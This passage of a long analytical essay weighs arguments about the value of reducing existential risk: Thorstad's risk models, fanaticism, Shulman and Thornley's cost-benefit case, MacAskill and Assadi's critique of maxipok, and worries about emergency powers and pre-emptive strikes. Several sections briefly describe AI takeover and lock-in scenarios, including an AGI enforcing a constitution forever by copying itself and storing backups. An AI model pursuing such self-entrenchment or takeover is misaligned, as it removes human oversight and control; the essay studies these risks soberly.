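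These results assume that every century has the same value. If the second century were worth twice as much as this one, the third three times as much, and so on, V would be v/r². At a risk of 20% that is 2.5 × 10^11, just above break-even, so even steady growth reverses the conclusion about the measure. If value grew with the square of time, V would be about 2 × 10^12. Thorstad considers both kinds of growth in the later version of the 2022 paper, *High risk, low reward*, and points out that they help the optimist far more than the pessimist. With steady growth and a risk of 0.1%, for example, V would be 10^16.

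But the population may well shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women average 1.66 children. It gives at most 30 billion future births, even if nothing ever threatens humanity. V would then be below break-even at any level of risk. The projection extends present trends over many centuries, and a later recovery in birth rates could lead to far more births than it predicts. Still, it is a reason to doubt that 10^16 is a cautious figure.

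### Whether the danger will pass

Most people who think that existential risk is high don't expect it to stay high forever. They usually accept the time of perils hypothesis, on which the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy, uses the term differently, for a dangerous period that may begin in the future.) If the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then falls from r to q,

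V = v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part is the value of the dangerous centuries. The second is the value of the safe period, multiplied by the chance that humanity reaches it, given that it survives this century. The table gives V in lives for v = 10^10 and r = 20%.

| Later risk per century (q) | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 5.0 × 10^10 |
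| 0.1% | 8.0 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^11 | 5.0 × 10^10 |
| 0.01% | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 5.2 × 10^10 |

If the danger lasts two centuries, V is above break-even in every row. If it lasts fifty centuries, V is hardly higher than if the danger never ended, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. *High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

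Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short period of danger. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Carl Sagan and Ord hope. Ord thinks that humanity could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to protect them. Uniting all countries would make that reason at most twenty times stronger, whereas risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to go from 20% to 0.01%. This reply probably underrates unity, which might also end the arms races that cause some of the danger. But neither Sagan nor Ord explains why unity should come soon.

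Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, this spending lowers the risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. However, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared catastrophes would come from new technology. Safety research, such as work on asteroid deflection, can also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to divide their spending optimally, but every country would prefer that others pay to protect the world.

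The third argument is that settling other planets would keep any single disaster from killing everyone. It would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. An engineered virus or a hostile AI might follow people to Mars. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

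Thorstad leaves out the argument that defenders of the hypothesis rely on most, which is that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by backing a single authority that prevents every later catastrophe. He says this raises questions too large for the paper. Commenters on the forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suggest other ways technology could bring lasting safety. Cheap sensors and sterilisation might stop any epidemic, and AI systems might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

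The critique *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that some dangers come only once. Humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence a single time, whereas nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist. The critique estimates a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5%, the author called it a subjective judgement. There seems to be no better evidence for the estimate, and the model's results are very sensitive to it.

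### How much a small chance of safety is worth

Thorstad concluded in 2022 that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, Richard Yetter-Chappell (2025) replies that this isn't enough to make V small. Expected value is an average over all possibilities, so even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the average large, unless an equally large bad possibility offsets it.

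The table shows how this works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. V is then

0.01 × (8 × 10^13) + 0.99 × (5 × 10^10) = 8.5 × 10^11,

more than four times the break-even figure. The chance of the safe future needs to be only about 0.2% for V to reach break-even.

In reply, Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, asks why anyone should give the time of perils hypothesis a probability as high as 1%. The strong version combines the claims that risk is now 10–20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less, and that it will stay there for perhaps a billion years without exception. He argues that people can invent endless stories about the far future, and since most of these conflict, most must have tiny probabilities. His example is a "time of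 carols", in which everyone has to listen to Christmas songs forever, and he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100. He thinks the time of perils needs supporting evidence before anyone gives it more than a trivial probability, and doubts that even 10^−15 is obviously right.

Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols. He is right that an improbable hypothesis still counts toward an expected value but, as Thorstad notes, how much it counts depends on how probable it is. At one in 100,000, the same safe future would add less than a billion lives to V, which is too little to matter here.

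The carols are also a poor comparison, because people want to survive and will keep trying to lower the risk, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. So a 0.2% probability that the risk falls to 0.01% doesn't seem high. Reaching 10^16 lives is harder, because with ten billion people per century, the later risk would have to be about one in a million per century. A single high-risk century could also undo much of the gain.

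The risk doesn't have to fall suddenly, either. A reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* pointed out that if the risk in the Nth century falls roughly as 1/N, the expected length of the future has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly as the time available increases. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 73 centuries in total, or 7 × 10^11 lives. This is above break-even but less than a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

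Uncertainty about r can mislead in a similar way. If r is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% forever, the average of V is about 5 × 10^12, nearly all of it from the low-risk case. But in that case, a measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk has much less risk to remove. The measure is worth fv either way, so uncertainty about r doesn't raise its value. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* warns against this kind of double counting, which combines a measure's benefits in a dangerous world with the value of the future in a safe one. The time of perils avoids the problem because the danger is high now and the future is long in the same scenario.

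### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

If a small chance of a large V can justify a measure, so can a much smaller chance of a much larger V. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10^52 happy people. The expected number of people is 10^48, so lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^20 would create 10^28 lives in expectation. On this reasoning, it hardly matters whether Thorstad's model makes the benefit a hundred times smaller.

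Philosophers call this way of reasoning fanaticism. On a fanatical theory, a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any guaranteed benefit. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a vast number of lives in return. Even if you think the promise is almost certainly false, the stranger can raise the number of lives until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

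*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that the obvious response, ignoring very small probabilities, has its own problems. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, but you can lower your chance of success by 1% of its present level in exchange for multiplying the number of people saved by ten. That looks like a good trade, and you can keep repeating it. After 2,000 trades, you have about two chances in a billion of saving an unimaginable number of people and will almost certainly save nobody.

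There are three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Standard utilitarianism, which uses expected value, has this result for the creation of good lives.
- Refuse at some point, which they call timidity. You must then turn down a vastly greater benefit to avoid a very slight increase in the chance of failure.
- Accept that each trade is an improvement but deny that the last position is better than the first. This means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

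Timidity has odd consequences, though it may sound like common sense. If extra lives matter less once there are enough of them, the value of saving someone may depend on how many people lived in a distant galaxy long ago. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the best action could then depend on such remote events, even though nobody can influence them.

The paradox is a reason not to reject expected value merely because it leads to fanaticism, since every alternative also has an implausible result. But it doesn't show that recklessness is the least bad option, and someone may reasonably be more confident that the mugger should get nothing than that any general theory of risk is correct.

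Whether actual work on existential risk is fanatical depends on how small a probability must be before one can ignore it. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds: about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from Émile Borel, and 5 × 10^−16 from Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the probabilities in the case for longtermism may not be small enough to ignore, at least when society as a whole is acting. It doesn't seem fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, even though the risk of dying is only about one in a million. They put the chance that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent an AI catastrophe higher, at one in 100,000 or more.

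The measure in the worked example lowers existential risk by 5 × 10^−7, which is below Borel's threshold but far above Monton's. Under Borel's rule, the measure fails because its benefit is treated as zero, while the 0.1% chance of a near-term catastrophe counts in full. But a thousand similar measures might together lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which few people would ignore, and a government that applied the threshold to each one separately would reject them all.

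Thorstad replies to Greaves and MacAskill that small probabilities multiply. A defender of reducing existential risk may need the time of perils hypothesis to be true, the future population to be very large and a particular moral theory to be right. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of all three is one in a million, and the chance that the measure itself makes a difference lowers the figure further. This doesn't refute the case for reducing existential risk, but a defender can't answer every objection by saying that 1% is enough.

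### Limits on adding up benefits

Even a person who accepts the probabilities may object to adding up many people's small claims. Many people think that no number of cured headaches could justify letting someone die. If weak claims can't add up to outweigh a much stronger one, a huge V may matter less than the arithmetic implies. Emma Curran and other philosophers have made this objection to longtermism. The measure in the example improves each possible future person's chance of existing by only one in two million, so each person's claim seems very weak.

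However, the measure also puts each living person at only a small risk. It causes 100,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, or a one in 80,000 chance of death for each. If small chances make for weak claims, both living and future people have weak claims. The risk to a living person is 25 times as large as the improvement in a future person's chance, but it is far from clear that this gap is wide enough to stop the smaller claims from adding up. Vaccination and road safety also give each person only a small chance of benefiting, so a strict ban on adding up such chances would count against them too.

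The objector can instead judge claims by what would actually happen, and say that the 100 million people who would die have stronger claims than people who would never exist. This version of the objection seems better. But a catastrophe that caused extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, and their claims are just as strong. Limits on aggregation can therefore weaken the argument from future lives and still leave a powerful reason to prevent extinction.

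### The case from present lives

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which the United States already applies to road safety and pollution.

They start with Ord's estimates of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century. Together these give a 17% chance per century, or about 1.85% per decade, of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. That would give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

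Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes better vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
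3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. If the cut is 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, benefits are more than five times costs. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

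The most doubtful number is the estimated cut in risk. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The answer is a matter of judgement, but the package passes even if it lowers the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the danger they estimate for the decade. The nuclear part of that danger is also uncertain, because whether a war would kill five billion people depends heavily on nuclear winter.

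They also claim, more ambitiously, that this policy would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. Many of the best measures against extinction, such as work on AI safety, also save present lives cheaply, so governments would fund them under either policy. Further spending would achieve less and less, partly because measures overlap. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

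Shulman and Thornley support this claim with general reasoning and don't estimate how much risk each policy would leave. The claim would fail if the most effective measure also placed a heavy burden on people now alive, as a long delay to advanced AI might. They acknowledge that refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild, are an exception. Refuges would save few of the people alive today but might greatly improve humanity's chance of recovering. Governments could still fund them if citizens cared enough about future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

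Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics, and not to press governments in private for more than citizens would willingly pay. The worked example would fail their test because it loses far more present lives than it saves.

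## Whether lowering existential risk can make the long-term future worse

In a hypothetical case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, small terrorist groups can obtain bioweapons capable of killing everyone on Earth. Governments could stop them by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, so civilisation would be 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok implies that governments should form the world government, but MacAskill and Assadi think this is the worse choice.

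### Existential and trajectory impact

The first two terms of the formula for backfire come from their paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, which writes them as

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

Here x is the action and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b, and Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact.

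Let Kb be 1. In the world government case, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95, so the calculation is

- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- total: −0.04.

If the future is worth 10^16 lives, the government does as much harm as losing 4 × 10^14 of them. Assuming a larger future doesn't change whether the gain outweighs this loss, because it multiplies both equally. It could if the loss were a fixed number of near-term deaths, since only the gain would grow.

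The case involves a loss of long-term value but not, by itself, any near-term deaths. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. Someone who cared only about preventing deaths in the coming decades would therefore favour the world government, and the objection to it comes from concern for the far future.

The result also depends on the danger lasting only a century. If it would otherwise continue at 1% per century for six centuries, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving it. A government that guaranteed survival but reduced the future's value by 5% would then be slightly better than no such government, assuming that most of the future's value lies beyond those centuries and nothing less drastic would work.

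### Why the rule needs futures to be all or nothing

Maxipok would be good advice if futures that are 5% worse hardly ever occurred. This relies on an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which is that nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, whatever people do. They also assume that people can change the chance of ending up with a worthless future, and that differences among the very good futures are tiny compared with the gap between good and worthless. Under these assumptions, trajectory impact can never be large.

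Under Dichotomy, the world government couldn't reliably make the future 5% worse. It might do no lasting harm, in which case forming it would be right. Or it might have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that makes the future worthless. Such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so forming the government would raise existential risk from 1% to 5%, and maxipok would count against forming it. In either case, following maxipok would lead to the option with the higher expected value.

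Bostrom himself accepted a condition of this kind. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". He thought it less useful if many equally plausible futures vary continuously in value. He described extinction as largely an either-or matter and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time.

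### Would good civilisations converge?

If this idea is right, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare such a civilisation to an object that comes close enough to a planet for gravity to capture it.

One argument for convergence comes from economics. People soon benefit less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but someone who wants to do good may value the millionth good deed as much as the first. Suppose a person's utility is 1,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. Once x reaches 1,000, another unit adds more utility if it is spent on moral goals. Someone with 2,000 units to spend will give half to moral goals, and someone with a million will give 99.9%. If future people are extremely rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good might spend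 most of their resources on it.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't fade in this way. A person might want to live as long as possible, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Many people might each want to be the richest, and competition among them could absorb any amount of wealth. Moral goals can also be mistaken. For example, a rich civilisation might build endless temples to the wrong god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

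These possibilities make near-certainty about convergence unjustified, but they don't show that convergence is unlikely. A strong tendency towards good values would still make many temporary mistakes less important.

### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a version of utilitarianism in which the value of an outcome is f(total wellbeing), where f always rises with wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. If f is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a civilisation with two units of wellbeing gets 96% of the maximum value, and one with two thousand gets almost exactly 100%. Cutting wellbeing by 5% from two units lowers value by about 0.8%. That is less than the 1% gain in the chance of survival, so on this view a world government that cut wellbeing by 5% would be worth having.

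The view has some intuitive support. A future might contain a hundred billion very happy people, free and at peace, on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. Few people would give up that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That future seems to have at least a large share of all the value a future could have.

But MacAskill and Assadi point out that the limit must fall within a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, most surviving civilisations won't get near it, and if it is too low, the world is already close to it, so a long future would add little. The value of an action may also depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, a problem that Beckstead and Thomas raised for similar theories. If there are many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost a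 straight line, so losing 5% of humanity's wellbeing again removes about 5% of the value humanity adds.

A limit on goodness also doesn't imply a limit on badness. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology might prevent this future by painlessly ending civilisation, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many sufferers. If that is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if its chance of success is above 90%. (The paper says the chance must be below 10%, apparently confusing success with failure.) It seems plausible that suffering adds up in this way, even if happiness doesn't.

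They then note that humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. If the value of one happy solar system is already close to the upper limit, a future that devoted all those star systems to suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even one chance in 10^22 of such a future would make extinction better in expectation than survival. This argument won't persuade someone who adopted an upper limit to stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions.

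Problems can arise even with ordinary probabilities, however. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) observes that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, because they may make the future long without making it happy. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and one in ten of the futures it saves is miserable. If a miserable future is as bad as a happy one is good, the measure has an expected gain of 0.8% of the value of a happy future. If a miserable future is ten times as bad, the measure has an expected loss of 0.1% of that value. Maxipok recommends the measure in both cases, because the measure raises the chance of a good future by 0.9 percentage points and the rule does not distinguish between extinction and worse outcomes.

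### When only the best uses of resources matter

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, this might be a computer that generates pleasant experiences as efficiently as physics allows. A civilisation that did anything else with its resources would then achieve almost nothing compared with one that filled space with valorium. In their precise version of the claim, the other good uses that are likely to occur are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the best.

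The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't support this conclusion, because future people won't choose among them at random. General Motors makes working cars even though nearly all arrangements of metal and rubber fail to make one.

Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether the best possible experience could be far better than the best people have known. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of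 the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. This suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known.

Such preferences are weak evidence about minds that people might one day design. Animals faced little evolutionary pressure to feel joy as intense as pain, because they can lose all chance of reproducing within minutes but can't gain anything comparable that quickly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right. They also argue that Dichotomy doesn't follow even if valorium exists, since some people may make valorium while others don't.

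### Divided resources and uncertain theories

If different groups settle different parts of space, the value of the future could depend on how much each group controls. Suppose only one good, called valorium, matters much, and the groups that want to produce it control 30% of the resources. The future then achieves about 30% of its possible value. Raising their share by one percentage point adds one point of possible value if humanity survives, whereas lowering extinction risk by one percentage point adds only 0.3 points of expected value. Nobody knows which would be easier, but work on raising the share clearly can't be dismissed.

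This argument is strongest when there are only a few groups. If 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 50% chance of using their resources well, the share of resources used well would almost always be between 48% and 52%. Surviving futures would again have nearly the same value, roughly as Dichotomy requires. But the groups would probably inherit laws and values from the same few societies on Earth. A change in those societies could affect all the groups at once, so their choices would not be independent.

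MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be sure of Dichotomy. Averaging a two-peaked distribution with one spread across the middle leaves substantial probability on futures in between. Suppose that forming the world government does no lasting harm and gains 0.01 if Dichotomy is true, but loses 0.04 if Dichotomy is false. Forming it is then worthwhile only if Dichotomy is more than 80% likely.

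That figure assumes that the stakes are equal in both cases. If the future were worth ten times as much under Dichotomy, a probability of 29% would be enough. MacAskill and Assadi recognize this problem but reply that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. Some methods give more weight to a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than the alternatives, but they give even more to one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, then ten billion times, and so on. Unless confidence in these theories falls just as fast, the most extreme one always determines the decision, which is another form of fanaticism.

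### How long a mistake would have to last

The duration of the world government's harm, "at all future times", matters more than the figure of 5%. Suppose civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, each equally valuable. If authoritarian control ended after a century, the loss would be 5% of one ten-millionth of the future, and the 1% gain in survival would be worth two million times as much. The loss would outweigh the gain only if control lasted more than 200 million years, a fifth of the future.

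If the regime had the same chance of collapsing every century, that chance would have to be below about one in two million. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives requires human survival to be about as stable. In a future of only 10,000 years, however, a 5% chance of collapse per century would be low enough. The objection to maxipok can therefore hold without an astronomically long future, but only if the harm lasts for a good part of the future.

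Most political systems in history would fail this test. MacAskill and Assadi think the coming century may be different because of lock-in, meaning that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They describe two ways this might happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could copy itself exactly, store backups far apart and check its current goals against the originals. Alternatively, groups might divide up space and keep their shares, because the distances between stars make each star system easy to defend, even against a much richer attacker.

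Earlier, shorter-lived events could determine what gets locked in. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use those years to gain another twenty, and AGI might arrive in that time. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but they give no figures for either. The mechanisms for lock-in are plausible, but nobody has tested whether an AI system can keep its goals for even a century while learning about a changing world.

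Doubts about lock-in wouldn't fully restore the case for maxipok. If nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, the right rule is to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating from humans survives. This differs from maxipok because an AI that killed everyone might carry on such a civilisation. There would then be much less reason to prioritise preventing an AI takeover.

### How much of the rule survives

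Some lock-ins are already existential catastrophes. A stable global dictatorship might qualify, as might an AI that kept humans alive the way humans keep pandas but made the future nearly worthless. In forum comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt suggests that most lock-ins with predictable effects might leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, a follower of maxipok would try to prevent most of them without needing a second goal. He grants exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

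This is an important reply to the practical side of the paper, though Cotton-Barratt offers it as an intuition and gives no evidence for "most". It can't defend the rule in the world government case, where the loss is only 5%. Calling a 5% loss an existential catastrophe wouldn't help either. Someone following maxipok would then have to treat the loss as no better than extinction, and prefer a 99% risk of extinction to a certain loss of 5%.

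Cotton-Barratt also thinks that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger rule than Bostrom's. Bostrom called maxipok only a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb isn't false just because it sometimes gives a bad answer. MacAskill and Assadi replace it with the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have accepted this claim even when he broadly believed in maxipok. He adds that replacing a rule of thumb requires showing that people would do better by following another, which the paper doesn't attempt.

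He is right about this, and the paper acknowledges that it is making the rule more precise. But its objection does apply to Bostrom's stronger 2003 statement about the priorities of standard utilitarians, if that statement is taken literally. A rule of thumb can be useful for choosing between research projects but a poor guide to founding a world government, because that decision would also greatly affect the quality of the future.

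MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This is broader than maxipok but harder to apply. Rival governments can agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing on which values should last forever, and each might see its own victory as an improvement. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, summarised it in *Against Maxipok*. One reader of the summary objects that people don't know whether stopping AI or pressing ahead would reduce existential risk. That uncertainty is at least as serious a problem for anyone trying to improve the values of the far future as it is for maxipok.

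Delaying permanent decisions requires less agreement. MacAskill and Assadi suggest clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. In their example, a world government with such a clause would still remove the 1% risk. If the clause left a 10% chance that the government became permanent, the expected loss would be 0.5%, and forming the government would be worthwhile. At a 20% chance, the expected loss would be 1%, which would cancel the gain. The same comparison applies to actual proposals for global surveillance and policing, but the officials who gain power from them may also decide whether that power lapses.

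## Emergency powers, surveillance and pre-emptive force

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Olle Häggström worries about politicians taking Bostrom's arithmetic literally, and he imagines a far more extreme measure than a world government whose powers expire. In his scenario, the head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and intends to wipe out humanity. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström writes that a president who has taken Bostrom's argument to heart may conclude that it is worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

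### The arithmetic of the strike

About 83 million people live in Germany. With V at 10^16, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction saves ten billion expected lives, or 120 for each person the strike kills. Even with 10^14 future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest scenario, the strike saves 100 million expected lives, more than it kills. The table shows how the result changes with the lunatic's chance of success, assuming the strike has no other effects.

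| Chance that the weapon works | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss with V at 10^16 | Deaths from the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120 million | 67 | 83 million | 83 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion | 83 million |
| 1 in 96 | 83 million | 10^14 | 83 million |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 10^15 | 83 million |

Häggström gives one reason why the president should hold back even on Bostrom's terms. Annihilating Germany would damage international stability and could easily raise the existential risk from nuclear war by more than one in a million. The same reasoning holds in the trade-off model, where e is 1 because the deaths are certain, and the strike lowers existential risk only if c, the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, is below one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that other nuclear powers join in, and a 0.05% chance that the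 resulting war ends in existential catastrophe. Then c is five in a million, and under maxipok the president should not strike.

But Häggström doubts that world leaders would understand this point. The reply also gets weaker as the threat grows. If the lunatic has a one in ten chance of succeeding, c would have to exceed 10% for maxipok to reject the strike. Häggström therefore abandons the calculation and adopts an absolute constraint that nobody may do certain things, however much future value is at stake. Bergström (2016), in a review also titled *Here Be Dragons*, finds that Häggström seems to accept that humanity should spend nearly everything it can on avoiding extinction, but also resists this conclusion, perhaps because it asks too much of people now alive.

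### Singer's and Torres's warnings

In *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) warns that a focus on extinction can make every other problem seem almost insignificant, and can justify almost anything that helps humanity survive long enough to leave Earth. Singer is a utilitarian, so his objection doesn't come from a belief in absolute constraints. He notes that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by the goal of communism, and the Nazis justified theirs by the goal of a thousand-year Reich. He doesn't suggest that anyone now working on existential risk would condone atrocities, but he points out that Marx never contemplated a reign of terror in his name either.

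One reader of Singer's column replied that this argument proves too much. A critic could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of farmed animals might be used to justify genocide, and he would rightly have carried on. The same objection could be made to any view that ranks problems by importance. The reply is a good answer to the idea that large numbers are dangerous in themselves. It is weaker when a government already has the weapons and believes that particular people are an obstacle to humanity's survival, as the president does in Häggström's story.

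Singer's remedy is to prefer measures that also benefit present and near-future people. Shulman and Thornley accept a similar limit in politics. Singer adds that helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else. He gives no evidence for this, and other readers doubted that such help reduces existential risk as much as direct work on the risk does.

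Émile Torres, a former supporter of existential risk research, gives a harsher version of the objection in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). In one example, a person must choose between a button that saves a million living people and one that raises the chance of 10^14 future lives by a millionth of a percentage point. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the expected numbers of lives are equal, so the person might as well toss a coin. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The essay concludes that longtermism contains all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe, and that people who believe the stakes are cosmic may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way.

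The buttons alone don't support that conclusion, because both save people. Someone can think that a small cut in extinction risk is as good as saving a million people and still think it wrong to kill a million people to get it. Torres infers from such comparisons that Bostrom's reasoning would have us sacrifice billions, which follows only if killing and failing to save are morally alike. Avital Balwit makes a related complaint in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021). Torres quotes Bostrom's line about priorities one to four without the words that limit it to standard utilitarians, and Balwit says Bostrom isn't a consequentialist.

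Haydn Belfield, another existential risk researcher, answers the nuclear example in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021). He calls it a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and adds that longtermism need not rest on utilitarianism and gives high priority to peace and disarmament. The table partly supports him. A president who counted only people now alive would also approve the strike if the weapon had more than a 1 in 96 chance of working. But counting 10^16 lives lowers that threshold more than a millionfold, to 1 in 120 million. An intelligence service could never rule out a danger that small, in Germany or anywhere else, so the longtermist version of the problem would arise far more often.

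### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

Many more governments declare emergencies than will consider a strike like the president's. Cremer and Kemp argue that research on existential risk could itself increase the risk through the measures it inspires (the response risks described earlier). Fear makes it easier to justify suspending ordinary laws, and fear of extinction could justify suspending almost all of them. Kemp calls the usual result the "stomp reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and shield it from scrutiny. The people who gain power may also be creating the danger, since armed forces and large technology companies build many of the most hazardous technologies.

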